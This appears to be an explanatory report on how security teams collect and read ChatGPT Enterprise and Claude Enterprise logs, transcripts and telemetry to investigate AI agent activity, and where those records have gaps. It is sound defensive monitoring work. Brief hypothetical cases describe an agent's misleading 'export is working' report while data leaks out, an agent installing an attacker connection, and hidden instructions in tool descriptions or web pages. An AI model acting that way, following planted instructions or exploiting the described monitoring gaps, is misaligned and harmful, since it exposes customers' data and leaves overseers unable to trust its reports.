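# What conversation logs show security teams about deployed AI chatbots and agents

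## What a conversation log is and how it reaches a security team

A conversation log is a stored record of what people asked an AI system and what it answered. Companies that give their staff chatbots or agents (AI systems that also act through other software) can collect these logs. Their security teams use them to look for leaked data, investigate incidents, and answer courts or regulators, roughly as they use email archives and sign-in records. A chatbot's log is mostly text. When an agent opens files, runs commands or queries other services on someone's behalf, the conversation log is only one of several records of those actions.

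An analyst may learn that an employee's agent touched a customer's file last Tuesday and have to say exactly what it did. In a training lesson for administrators (November 2026 copy), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists similar questions, such as who touched a particular account and what Claude produced in a sensitive conversation. Anthropic says a company can answer them only from records it was already keeping.

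### One task and the records it leaves

Suppose the employee asked the agent to summarise the renewal terms in the customer's contract. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it replies with a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool (here a file reader) and its input (the location of the contract). Software on the employee's computer carries out the request and sends back a tool result, here the text of the contract, which the model uses to write its summary. The whole exchange, until the employee starts a new conversation, is one session, and it can leave four kinds of record.

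| Record | What it can hold for this task | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit event | Account, time, network address, type of event | Who used the system, when, and from where? |
| Transcript | The prompt, the tool call, the contract text, the summary | What did the employee ask, and what did the model request, receive and reply? |
| Telemetry | Order and duration of steps, tool names, success or failure, approvals | How did the task run, and did a person approve each action? |
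| Ordinary computer, network and application logs | Programs started, files opened, connections made, documents fetched | What happened on the machine and in the systems around it? |

The audit event contains the least information of these. A sample in Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* (documentation from late 2026) consists of a user's email address and account number, a network address, a description of the browser, a time, and the fact that this user created a chat. It includes none of the chat's text. An event whose type ends in "viewed" means that an app loaded the item from Anthropic's servers, possibly in the background, and an event under a user's name can come from a process that Anthropic runs on that user's behalf. An analyst therefore can't conclude from one "viewed" event that the employee looked at the chat at that time.

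To see what happened in a session, the analyst needs the transcript. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (November 2026 copy) includes a short specimen in which a user asks Claude to fix a failing test in a code file. Claude says it will read the file first and calls a tool named Read with the file's location. The tool result contains the opening of the file. Claude then replies that the test relied on an out-of-date timestamp and that it has updated it, but the specimen contains no tool call that writes to the file. The specimen is an invented illustration and presumably omits the edit to save space. In a real case, the analyst would have only the model's claim that it changed the file, because the evidence of a model's actions in a transcript is its tool calls and their results.

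Tool results may not show everything a tool did. Anthropic assembles the transcripts of sessions on employees' computers from the requests that reach its servers, so they show what Claude was asked and what it returned, but, in Anthropic's words, "not what occurred on the device". If a command accessed ten files but printed the name of only one, the transcript would include only that name.

Telemetry comes from the running software. Much of it follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the format and delivery of such records. Its basic unit of tracing is the span, a timed record of one operation, which can be nested inside the span of a larger one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, describes the span for a single model call, which ends in either a response or a request for a tool call. According to an undated guide from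 Anthropic, tracing is off by default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When it is on, each user prompt gets its own span, with the model calls and tool calls nested beneath it. Each tool call has two further spans beneath it, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an undated help article on its office-work agent, says the exported events include whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already granted a permission under which it ran automatically. On Tuesday's question, telemetry can therefore show whether the employee let the agent open the contract or a standing permission did. It may not show which contract the agent opened, because both guides describe prompt text and tool inputs as off by default. If the company never changed that setting, the record could show that a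 file reader ran successfully without naming the file.

### Joining the records together

The computer's own logs come closest to recording what physically happened, but they are hard to interpret. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a research tool for monitoring agents from the operating system, gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in a login module. To carry out that request, an agent may open many files, compile code and run tests. Each step produces low-level log entries, which are mixed in with entries from everything else the computer is doing. The entries don't show why the agent opened a given file.

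Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentLoupe* that application logs hold the prompts and the tool calls that the agent software declares but miss effects that come later and elsewhere, while machine logs hold the processes, files and connections but lack the request behind them. In the paper's test case, an agent installs a scheduled job that opens a connection to an attacker an hour later. The transcript can include the installation, but the connection appears only in the machine's logs, because it comes from a program that the agent never started directly, at a time when the agent may no longer be running.

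Companies usually join these records in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* (documentation from late 2026) lists which fields to match: the account number with the company's staff directory, the network address with network and computer logs, and the time with any other record. Our analyst would start from the audit event, find the laptop that had the network address in that event on Tuesday, and search the laptop's file records for the minutes around the session.

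The last of those steps rests on timing alone, and here Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, have an objection. Suppose the employee had given the same agent two jobs that afternoon. Each document it read and each message it posted appears correctly in some log. Yet if no field records which job an action belonged to, two different ways of dividing the actions between the jobs fit the same logs equally well, and no amount of searching will choose between them. (Their worked example misfires. It divides six actions first by trace and then by tool, and both divisions give the first job the same three actions on Google Drive. Moving any one action across repairs it.)

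This theorem is close to true by definition. How much it matters in practice depends on how often an agent's jobs overlap and whether some identifier already links the actions in each job. Cowork's telemetry gives all events that follow from one prompt a shared identifier. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a SIEM maker owned by Cisco, argue that such session and task numbers break down when an agent hands work to other agents or retries after a failure, because one job then spreads over several sessions. They want software to label each action with its job as the action runs. When one employee is running a single session and there is little other activity, the ordinary method of matching by account and time will probably be enough.

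### Pull and push

Records reach these systems in two ways. In a pull arrangement, the vendor stores them and the customer's software fetches them, typically through a compliance API, an interface that gives an authorised customer its audit events and, on some plans, its transcripts. An undated Anthropic guide for government customers, whose version provides only audit events, describes the usual method. A small program runs on a schedule, fetches new events, forwards each one to the SIEM, and records where the next run should start. It sets that point an hour before the newest event it has fetched, because events can arrive out of order, and discards the duplicates. Elastic, which makes search and security software, offers a connector that checks for new Anthropic events every five minutes by default (undated documentation). Anthropic makes most events available within a minute, so an alert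 may come about six minutes after the act. That is fast enough for investigating past activity but slow for stopping an agent that is currently copying files.

In a push arrangement, the software sends out records while it is running. They go to a collector, a receiving server at an address the customer's administrator has entered. Cowork's telemetry works this way. It sends no data until someone enters an address, then starts sending events immediately. The customer runs the collector and the storage behind it.

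A pull program that breaks down over a weekend can later retrieve what it missed if the vendor still has it. Anthropic's government feed, for example, covers the latest 30 days. With push, the customer owns the stored copy, but a delivery failure can leave a gap in it. If the script that supplies Claude Code's credentials for the collector fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Neither arrangement covers the period before someone turned on recording. Anthropic's feed of audit events starts when the customer first enables the compliance API, and the company does not add earlier activity, except for one special category of event.

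### What the collected records are for

Two other kinds of tool use the same records as the SIEM. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines both in a help article (June 2026 copy). Data loss prevention (DLP) tools scan for sensitive material leaving the organisation, such as customer details in a prompt or an uploaded file. eDiscovery tools help lawyers find, collect and hand over electronic records as evidence. In Tuesday's case, a DLP tool might flag the bank details in the contract, and lawyers would have a use for an eDiscovery tool if the customer sued.

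A data loss prevention (DLP) tool cannot stop sensitive text from reaching the model if it only checks records fetched afterwards. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, an undated catalogue of other companies' products, lists a Nightfall AI tool that looks for personal data, passwords and source code in Claude chats and uploads. The entry describes the tool as "monitor-only", with alerts to administrators and notices to users. Anthropic's lesson for administrators says that a record is not a control unless somebody reviews it, and the same applies to these alerts.

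Stopping the text before it reaches the model requires a different mechanism, placed between the user and the model. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (November 2026 copy) describes one for business customers. When an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation so far to a server run by the customer or its security supplier and waits up to five seconds by default for a verdict of allow or deny. A denied prompt never reaches the model. The server also checks tool results before the model reads them and, if the customer has turned that option on, can check tool calls before they run. In the contract example, the server could have intervened when the employee made the request, when the agent tried to open the file, or when the contract's text came back. Blocking the text when it came back would keep it from the model, but the agent's software would already have opened the file.

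Later review is still useful after this check. The server gives no verdict on the model's final response, cannot redact one line of a prompt and let the rest through, and never receives images, so a screenshot of the contract would pass without inspection. If the server is down, Anthropic either blocks every request or lets them all through unchecked, depending on the customer's setting. This kind of check also has to assess each step within seconds, based on what has happened so far, while an analyst who reads the transcript a week later has the whole session and any related machine logs.

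### Three parties with different views

When a customer's security team conducts an inquiry, it can draw on its own computers, network and applications, plus whatever the vendor returns, which is less than the full conversation. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude's transcripts leave out reasoning text (the text a model writes before it answers or acts) and, for sessions on employees' computers, replace the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) with a placeholder. Some messages come back empty with the label "not captured". Anthropic cautions that this label does not prove that no record exists, because content that its data policies withhold from the customer gets the same label.

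The vendor receives every request that reaches its servers and generates every response, including the parts it does not send back, regardless of how much it then chooses or is required to store. Its staff can sometimes view customer data. Anthropic, for example, lists an event type for customers that records when an Anthropic employee accessed their data for a permitted reason. But the vendor cannot see the customer's document store or network logs, and it sees only what the agent sent from the laptop of the customer's employee.

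An outside investigator, such as a forensic firm or a regulator, has neither set of records and depends on what the other two hand over. Anthropic advises customers to store exported records with their source, the query that produced them, the time, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the record. Its lists don't include a total count, so whoever runs the export should also note where it began and ended and how many records it yielded. Otherwise, nobody can later check that it is complete. Requests to the compliance API are also recorded as audit events, so the investigator can check who retrieved the evidence and when. An outside company whose server the agent contacted has connection times and network addresses in its own logs, but not the prompts that would explain them.

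## ChatGPT Enterprise: log files that security tools download

OpenAI provides log files for security tools to download from ChatGPT Enterprise, its version of the chatbot for large organisations. The company has rebuilt this system since 2024, and in June 2026 it removed the method existing tools had used to fetch conversations.

### From queries to files

The first version of the Compliance API dates from 18 July 2024. According to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), it gave customers time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, stored memories, lists of users, and the settings of custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions and files). Eight integrations for data loss prevention (DLP) and eDiscovery launched with it.

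That interface returned records as they stood at the time of the request, which can cause problems when a conversation continues later. Sumo Logic, a SIEM maker, warned in its 2025 connector documentation that a conversation updated after a long gap might be fetched again and create duplicates.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI made the API part of a new Compliance Logs Platform. The platform produces JSONL files, which are text files with one record per line. Each file covers a fixed period and becomes available within minutes. OpenAI's copy does not change afterwards, but anyone can edit a downloaded copy. The first logs covered administrator changes, sign-ins and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI added a new log of conversation messages on 5 March 2026 and removed the old conversation route on 5 June.

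### Who is covered and who can grant access

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* (November 2026 copy) lists two eligible plans, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so the company's logs don't show a contract that an employee pastes into a personal account. The logs also omit traffic from software that a company builds on OpenAI's API Platform, the service through which programs call the models directly, according to undated documentation from Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose product reads the ChatGPT logs. The API Platform has its own audit log, which OpenAI's undated reference page *Audit Logs* describes as a list of user actions and configuration changes, such as the creation of an access key. A company with a customer-service bot on that platform therefore needs another record of what the bot said.

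To fetch ChatGPT logs, a collector needs an Admin key, a secret string that it sends with each request. According to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* (November 2026 copy), each key works for one workspace, which is an organisation's shared ChatGPT environment. Only an owner of that workspace can give a key access to conversation messages. Ordinary administrators can grant access to some other categories, including audit, sign-in and app logs. (ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces can also have Admin keys, but the compliance documentation doesn't mention that plan.)

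This division protects employees' privacy less than it might seem. App logs can contain the queries that ChatGPT sent to connected services and the data that came back. An administrator who cannot grant access to chats might still be able to issue a key that gives access to what ChatGPT retrieved from an employee's Slack. OpenAI warns that individual log categories can contain sensitive information.

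A key also stops working if the person who created it loses the required role or the company deactivates their account, so collection can end on the day a workspace owner leaves. Keys that owners create can default to having no expiry date and full permissions, which would let a logging tool change the workspace as well as read from it. Section's *OpenAI Compliance API Connector*, a July 2026 guide to a reporting product, tells customers to choose read-only access.

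### How a collector gets the files

OpenAI (2025) provides a sample script for downloading the log files. The script first requests a list of files, specifying the workspace, one log category and a start time. The reply contains the files' identifiers, the end time of the period they cover, and a flag for whether more files remain. The script downloads each file and, if more remain, sends another request starting from that end time. A scheduled collector starts its next run from the last end time it received, and has to repeat the process for every category.

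OpenAI's script has no overlap between runs, whereas Anthropic's guide for government customers has collectors go back an hour on each run to catch late events. The script may not need an overlap if each file is complete when it appears, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain what happens to an event that arrives after its file has closed.

The collector's settings also determine which logs it retrieves. Cribl's *OpenAI Compliance Logs Source* (June 2026 copy), the manual for a data-routing product, says that a customer who collects for a whole organisation rather than a workspace can get only the two app categories. Cribl also advises customers to select the fewest categories that satisfy their policy, because each one adds to the volume of data. This is reasonable for routine monitoring, but an investigation may need several categories to reconstruct one conversation.

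### What each log contains

Elastic published field lists and sample records for eight categories in September 2026. Cribl's manual includes a ninth, for a spreadsheet plugin.

| Log category | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Conversation messages | Text of user and assistant messages, conversation title, names of tools used, web addresses cited |
| App activity | Queries to connected services such as Slack, and their responses |
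| App connections | Who connected or disconnected a service, and when |
| Codex | Prompts, responses, tool inputs and results, approvals, changes to plugins and working environments |
| Codex security | Findings from code scans, and changes to the scans' settings |
| Workspace agents | Changes to agents, their runs and messages, use of connected services and memory |
| Administrator changes (audit) | Roles, invitations, features and policies, as well as requests for the logs themselves |
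| Sign-ins | Logins, logouts, network address, approximate location |
| Spreadsheet plugin | Activity in the plugin |

These lists describe what Elastic's connector stores, so OpenAI's records may contain fields that Elastic leaves out. The lists are still detailed enough to show where an investigator would find most actions and where gaps are likely.

Suppose the employee in the earlier contract example had used ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had searched Slack for the renewal terms. The message log would contain the question, the answer and the names of any tools used. Elastic's fields for that log don't include a tool's input or result, so the analyst would have to look up the conversation's identifier in the app log. Elastic's sample record from the app log shows a Slack search for messages in a general channel since 14 July, limited to 20 results, and includes the user's email address. A separate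 response record can hold what Slack returned. The sample has no identifier that links the request to a particular message or response, so if one conversation included several Slack searches, the analyst would probably have to use timestamps to match each request to its message and response.

The message log gives less detail about ChatGPT's built-in tools. If ChatGPT searches the web, Elastic's fields can hold the tool's name and the addresses cited in the answer, but not the addresses of pages that ChatGPT opened and did not cite. The fields may therefore lack the address of a malicious page that gave ChatGPT hidden instructions.

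It is less clear whether collectors receive uploaded files. OpenAI included them in the 2024 API, and Enkrypt AI says its integration covers the contents of files uploaded during a conversation. But Elastic's fields for conversation messages don't include one for attachments, and neither company explains how a collector finds the file attached to a message. A customer can check by uploading a harmless test file and seeing what its collector receives.

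Codex has the fullest log of tool use, which includes the prompt, the response, the input and result of a tool call, and a person's decision to approve or deny a suggested call. Session, turn and call identifiers let an analyst put these records in order. The categories also show which form of Codex the employee used, such as the command-line program or the web version.

Customers can build their own agents, called workspace agents, inside ChatGPT. The log for these agents can show what started a run (a user, a schedule or another program), what the agent wrote, and which action it took in a connected service. It can also include a snapshot of the agent's instructions. In Elastic's sample, an employee publishes a sales agent that can read from Salesforce, a customer database, with user approvals set to "never". An investigator could tell from this record that the agent didn't need approval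 for each read.

But the fields for those actions include only a name and a completion status, not the data sent or returned. The app log might hold that data, since it covers connected services, but Elastic's documentation doesn't make clear whether it includes calls made by workspace agents. This is worth testing before relying on an agent that runs on a schedule, because there may be no employee who watched the run and can supply the missing details.

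None of Elastic's fields holds reasoning text. The sample Codex response records 600 reasoning tokens (word fragments that models process), but its only text is one sentence about reorganising a file. The log can therefore show that the model produced reasoning, and roughly how much, but not its content. If an agent did something strange, the analyst would have to infer why from its prompts, messages and actions.

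### Locked and temporary chats

ChatGPT users can lock a chat behind a PIN, but its messages still appear in the log. OpenAI says the PIN controls access within ChatGPT and does not prevent authorised access through the Compliance Platform. An employer can therefore still read a chat that the PIN hides from someone who picks up the user's unlocked laptop.

Temporary chats seem to get similar treatment. Elastic's message fields include a marker for temporary conversations, which would be of little use if those chats never reached the log. OpenAI's compliance documentation doesn't discuss temporary chats. Employees who use either feature may expect more privacy than they have, so a company should tell them what it collects.

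### Matching events to current settings

Many log records identify a user, a custom GPT or a project only by a code. To look up the code, a collector queries the part of the older API that OpenAI has kept, which reports the current state of the workspace. Fivetran's data-copying service uses both the logs and this API. According to its manual, *OpenAI Compliance Platform* (June 2026 copy), the service adds new log records to those it already has, but re-imports the current lists of users, GPTs, projects and other items on every run.

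The current state may differ from the state at the time of an incident. If someone rewrote a GPT's instructions on Wednesday, a query on Thursday would return the new instructions, even though Tuesday's conversation used the old ones. The audit log may help show that the instructions changed, but to recover the old text reliably, the company needs its own dated copy from before the change.

### What security products do with the records

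A SIEM can combine events from different log categories that look harmless separately. Elastic suggests searching for sign-ins from unexpected places and for unusual connections to outside services. An analyst could search for accounts that show both within an hour, then read what those accounts asked ChatGPT to retrieve. Analysts can also use the audit log to detect misuse of the logging system. Elastic's sample audit event records a request for the list of log files, with part of the key used and the network address the request came from.

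Netskope (2024), one of the launch partners, offered DLP policy enforcement through the original API. Some DLP products can also delete material from ChatGPT, which OpenAI gives as an example of DLP use. Theta Lake, whose undated product page describes archiving for ChatGPT Enterprise, offers legal holds, which preserve records that lawyers may need for a case. A company that uses both should make sure the DLP tool doesn't delete evidence, because OpenAI says deleted data can't be recovered.

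### How the 2026 change could interrupt monitoring

Customers had from 5 March to 5 June 2026 to move their conversation collection to the new logs, and many relied on another company to do it for them. Splunk's add-on for its SIEM shows why that was risky. According to a May 2026 copy of its manual, the add-on fetched conversations through the older interface. It also downloaded the new log files, but only those for administrator changes, app activity, app connections and Codex.

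If nobody had updated this add-on by 5 June, chats would presumably have stopped arriving while the other records continued. A security team could easily have missed the loss, because the dashboard would still have received new data every day. An alert for a sudden fall in the number of conversation messages would catch this. The team would need to act quickly, since OpenAI keeps these log files for only 30 days and Section warns that a long outage leaves permanent gaps.

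OpenAI's list of compatible products does not reliably show which partners have completed the change. In a June 2026 copy of the help page, OpenAI described some partners' work on the new message logs as still in progress. In the November copy, OpenAI no longer mentions work in progress and names only Relativity, an eDiscovery company, as supporting those logs. OpenAI also says there that all partners support the other data types.

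Products other than Relativity can evidently read the messages. Elastic's September documentation describes collecting them, and Elastic is on OpenAI's broader list of partners. Cribl's and Fivetran's manuals also covered the message log by June. OpenAI may not have added these products to its page, or it may count only partners that have passed a test it doesn't describe. Some of this support is also new. Elastic's connector is at version 0.1.0, and Fivetran calls its own a private preview.

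The missing name does not settle the question for other partners on the list, including Microsoft, whose Purview compliance suite can collect ChatGPT records. A customer can check by sending a message with a distinctive phrase from a test account and searching for it in the security product a few hours later. Repeating the test after each connector update would also catch the next format change.

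## Claude Enterprise: transcripts of chats and of agents on employees' computers

Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, includes a Compliance API that returns audit events and chats. Since August 2026, it has also returned transcripts of agents' sessions. Before then, a company could retrieve a chat in which an employee asked about a contract, but not a session in which an agent edited the contract.

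### The gap before August 2026

Cowork, Anthropic's office-work agent, can read, change and permanently delete files in any folder an employee opens to it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it launched as a preview on 12 January 2026 and became generally available on 9 April. During the preview, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (copy of 27 March 2026) warned customers that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork's activity. Session histories stayed on the employee's computer, and administrators could not export them. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

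Syracuse University switched Cowork off for everyone, and its February 2026 notice, *Claude Cowork*, gives the missing records as the most critical reason. The university also worried that a session's history might stay on a laptop indefinitely, or disappear when somebody wiped the machine. It suggested Claude Code, the programming agent, as an alternative, and said its enterprise audit infrastructure covered that product.

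Security teams probably could not get Claude Code transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, though some audit events for Claude Code may have existed. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation listed chats, files, projects and project attachments as the only content the API could return. The June copy of Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* doesn't mention Claude Code or Cowork sessions.

Customers could easily have missed this. In May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations that could receive "conversation content", which then meant chats, uploaded files and projects. A company could have connected one of those products, seen Claude conversations arrive, and assumed that the agents' conversations were among them. For Cowork, the available substitute was telemetry, which also covered files read or modified, according to Anthropic's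 *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

The transcripts became available in August, when Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for both agents. Anthropic still called the coverage a beta on 25 August, and *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the vendor Harmonic Security, dates general availability to 26 August. The guide also warns that the audit log that owners can download as a spreadsheet file still contains no Cowork events.

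Switching on the API does not give a customer access to agent sessions on employees' computers that ended before Anthropic began capturing the customer's sessions. Someone investigating an earlier Cowork session would need the history on the employee's laptop, if it is still there, and any telemetry the company collected.

### What the API covered by November

Anthropic extended the coverage several times during the autumn. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that transcripts from its Microsoft 365 add-ins left beta on 24 September. The late October copy of Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* adds several products in beta. That copy doesn't mention transcripts from Claude Tag, which lets employees give Claude tasks in Slack, but Anthropic had listed them by 10 November.

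| Product | Where it runs | Type of record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chat | Anthropic's servers | Chat | Covered before August |
| Cowork in the desktop app; Claude Code in a terminal, the desktop app or a code editor | Employee's computer | Local session | Covered since August |
| Add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook | Microsoft's desktop or web apps | Local session | Out of beta since 24 September |
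| Claude Science; Claude in Chrome; add-ins for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Employee's computer or Google's apps | Local session | In beta in late October |
| Cowork started on the web or a phone | Cloud | Remote session | Covered since August |
| Claude Tag | Cloud, or machines the customer supplies | Remote session | Listed by 10 November |

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent in places. In a help article copied on 25 November, Anthropic still describes the Microsoft 365 coverage as a beta and leaves out Claude Tag, the Google add-ins and Claude in Chrome. The technical documentation is probably the better guide, since it gives the exact label for each product's sessions in the records.

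Anthropic is also merging Cowork into ordinary chat, which makes the division between chats and sessions less clear. If an Enterprise customer has turned on the merged version, a collector must request the conversation as a chat, even if part of it ran as an agent in the cloud. Support for this has been in beta since 8 October. A company that reads only the session records would miss the agent's work in these conversations.

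Some connected security products read only certain types of record. In the same catalogue, Anthropic describes Above Security's integration as covering chats and sessions from Claude Code and Cowork, but for Datadog it mentions only audit logs from the Claude Platform, the service for companies that build their own software on Claude. The test-message check suggested for ChatGPT works here too, but the message has to be part of an agent task, because an ordinary chat won't show whether agent sessions reach the product.

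Companies on the cheaper Team plan can use Cowork but not the Compliance API, which is available only to Enterprise and Claude Platform customers, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* (October 2026 copy) lists telemetry as an option for Team customers.

### How Anthropic makes a local transcript

Anthropic assembles the transcript of a local session from the requests that reach its servers. The customer installs nothing extra on the computer, because the agent's software already has to send the model the conversation so far, with any new tool results, at every step.

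In transcripts of agents on employees' computers, the model's words and tool calls are better evidence than the tool results. Anthropic generated the words and tool calls, so it can check them against its own records. The tool results come from software on the employee's computer, and Anthropic can confirm only that it received them. If malware or a determined employee changed a result before it left the computer, the transcript would presumably contain the changed version without any warning.

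The times in a transcript are also approximate, because all messages that Anthropic reconstructs from one request share that request's time. In the published example, the user's prompt and Claude's request to read a test file are both timed at 14:02:11, and the file's text and Claude's final reply are both timed at 14:02:38. The software must have read the file during those 27 seconds, so an analyst should search the laptop's logs for that period. The analyst should also keep the messages in the order Anthropic returns them, because sorting by time could change the order of those with the same timestamp.

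The session record identifies the user and the product but doesn't include a network address or device name. If the employee has both a laptop and a desktop computer, the analyst needs audit events or telemetry to work out which one ran the session. The task may also continue in another session record, because clearing the conversation's context starts a new session.

### A specimen session

Suppose an employee asks Claude Code to find out why last night's billing export failed, and pastes in a screenshot of the error. Claude reads a 60,000-byte log file with a database password near the top. It then runs a script already on the laptop. The script repeats the export, copies customer records to an outside server, and prints "Export complete". Claude replies that the export is working again.

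This table shows what the security team would receive if its collector used Anthropic's default settings.

| Item | What the transcript contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (Claude's standing instructions) | A marker saying that the content is not shown | Absent |
| Descriptions of the tools available to Claude | No entry | Absent |
| The employee's typed request | Full text | Visible |
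| Screenshot | A placeholder for an image | Absent |
| Claude's reasoning text | No entry | Absent |
| Tool call to read the log file | Tool name and file location | Visible |
| Text of the log file | First 10,000 bytes, including the password | Cut short |
| Tool call to run the script | The command Claude wrote | Visible |
| Script's printed output | "Export complete" | Visible |
| Copying of records to the outside server | No entry | Absent |
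| Claude's reply | Full text | Visible |

The transcript includes every typed message in the session but omits the most serious event. The command shows only the script's name, because Claude neither wrote nor read the script. If Claude had written it, its contents would appear in the tool call that created the file. The team would have to find the script on the laptop and look for the outside connection in network logs.

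The format also has no field for whether the employee approved the command. Telemetry from Cowork and Claude Code can show this if the company was collecting it at the time.

### What Anthropic leaves out

Without the reasoning text, the analyst has to infer why Claude ran the script, as with ChatGPT. Claude's transcripts also lack token counts, so the analyst can't see how much the model wrote before it acted.

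The missing system prompt matters if the company or a product developer gave Claude unusual instructions. Since 15 October, a beta feature of the API has returned part of this background, the personal instructions that each employee has saved for Claude chat and Cowork. Anthropic's description doesn't mention earlier versions of these instructions, so a company should probably keep dated copies, as it would for custom GPTs.

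Other instructions do appear in the transcript, but as ordinary messages from the user. Programmers often keep a file called CLAUDE.md in a project to tell Claude how to work on it, and its text appears this way. So do skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, when the software sends them as messages. An analyst who finds "skip the security checks" in a user message can't assume that the employee typed it, because a colleague may have put it in the project file months earlier.

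A malicious supplier could put instructions to Claude in a tool's description, which Claude reads to learn what the tool does. The transcript would include Claude's calls to the tool and the text the tool returned, but not the description. An analyst might therefore see Claude send a file somewhere but not see the instruction that caused it.

Anthropic also leaves web search results out of local transcripts, keeping the search query and a count of the omitted items. It removes the source citations from Claude's answers too. An investigator who suspects that a web page misled the model may have to find the page through network logs or by repeating the search.

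Session transcripts never include images or PDFs. Local transcripts have a placeholder where each one was, but remote transcripts omit them with no placeholder, so an analyst may not notice that one is missing. For ordinary chats, the API can return uploaded files, though Anthropic may have kept only the extracted text of some Word, PowerPoint and PDF uploads.

### Two size limits

Anthropic cuts each tool input, and each piece of text in a tool result, to 10,000 bytes by default. That is perhaps 1,600 words of English, which many log files and most contracts exceed. A collector can raise the limit to about 1 MiB per item, roughly a hundred times as much, by changing two settings in its request. Ordinary messages have the higher limit by default.

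The default limit is a poor choice for investigations. A DLP tool that scans only the first 10,000 bytes of a customer list would miss a bank account number further down and might report the session as clean. Anthropic does not provide text beyond the higher limit, so the company would need the original file to see the rest.

Truncation can also break automated searches. Anthropic sends tool inputs as structured data, and cutting off the end makes an input invalid, so a program that needs the full structure may reject it. The program should first check for the flag that marks each shortened item. Truncation is a particular problem for Claude Science, which contacts outside services from within code that Claude writes rather than through separately named tools. If that code is long and contacts a patient database in its last few lines, the default limit could remove the only mention of the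 database.

### Labels for missing, unverified and rewritten messages

An empty message in a local transcript comes with a reason, such as that the content is older than the company's retention period or that a single message was too large to return. The reason "client_aborted" means that the software closed the connection or cancelled the request before the response was complete. The transcript then includes none of the response, even if part of it had already appeared on the employee's screen. An employee could therefore read most of an answer and cancel before the end, and the security team would see only the question. Most cancelled responses will be innocent, but a pattern of them after sensitive questions would be worth asking about.

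Anthropic applies the label "client_asserted" to replies attributed to Claude that it can't match to responses it has recorded. The software on the laptop sends the earlier conversation with its requests, and that history can include replies Claude never gave. The label could expose a forged conversation, such as one in which Claude seems to have recommended a fraudulent payment, but it doesn't prove forgery. If a session was already running when capture began, Claude's earlier replies would probably get the same label, because Anthropic would have no recorded responses to compare them with.

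Another marker appears where the software has rewritten the conversation. Models can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software may replace earlier messages with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The transcript keeps the original messages before the marker and continues with the new text after it. From that point, Claude may have acted on the summary rather than the original messages. For example, if the summary left out the instruction "do not contact the customer", that could explain an email that looks like disobedience.

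But a company that deletes conversations after a set period may not be able to read the summary, because Anthropic withholds the rewritten text up to and including its last message from Claude and adds a second marker showing that text was withheld. This is presumably meant to keep a summary from preserving material past its deletion date, but it also removes the text that an investigator would most want to compare with the original.

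In remote transcripts, a message has a flag if its content is unavailable, but the documentation describes no equivalent label for unverified history.

### Sessions that never appear

The same copy of Claude Code on the same laptop may be covered in the morning and uncovered in the afternoon, because coverage depends on how the employee connects to the model. As of 13 November, Anthropic provides no transcripts for Claude Code sessions that

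- use a key from the Claude Console, where developers manage direct access to Anthropic's models
- reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- run on cloud infrastructure instead of the employee's computer, including scheduled ones.

The last item is easy to misread. Anthropic uses "remote session" only for Cowork and Claude Tag, so a company that receives remote sessions could wrongly conclude that it is also receiving Claude Code's cloud work.

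The API also omits local sessions under zero data retention. For customers that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy rules, it returns local sessions only from Cowork and Claude Code. Personal accounts are not covered, because capture requires the employee to be signed in with the company's Enterprise account.

Some of Anthropic's automated services, including hosted code reviews and security scans of a company's software, make their own calls to the model. Anthropic says customers see the results of those calls but not their transcripts.

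An analyst can't tell from a failed lookup which of these gaps applies. When the analyst requests a local session's transcript by its identifier, Anthropic returns the same "not found" response whether the session never existed, belongs to an organisation the key can't read, has passed its retention period or was under zero data retention. The analyst shouldn't report that response as evidence that no session took place.

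A company has to collect its own telemetry on the Claude Code sessions that the API omits, or block the ways of connecting that produce them. It can look for gaps by comparing the machines that run Claude Code with the employees whose sessions appear in the API. An employee who uses Claude Code every day but has no sessions in the API is probably connecting in a way that the API doesn't cover.

### Whose session was it?

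Some sessions belong to an agent rather than an employee. This happens when Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, and it can happen when somebody mentions Claude in a Slack channel. The user field in these records is empty. A separate field, "started_by_user", identifies the person who started the run, although it may also be empty for Claude Tag.

Suppose a company wants a record of everything a departing employee did with Claude in October. To find her remote sessions, an analyst has to retrieve the full list for the month and search the "started_by_user" field. Filtering by her account would miss her scheduled tasks and the agent-owned sessions she started from Slack, because Anthropic excludes agent-owned sessions from results filtered by user. The analyst has to use the list because the field is always empty in the response that contains the transcript.

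The person who started a session may not have asked for a particular action Claude took in it. Several people can write in one Slack thread, and any of them could have told Claude to delete a file. Individual messages in these sessions can include the sender's account number, which is better evidence of who gave an instruction than the name attached to the session.

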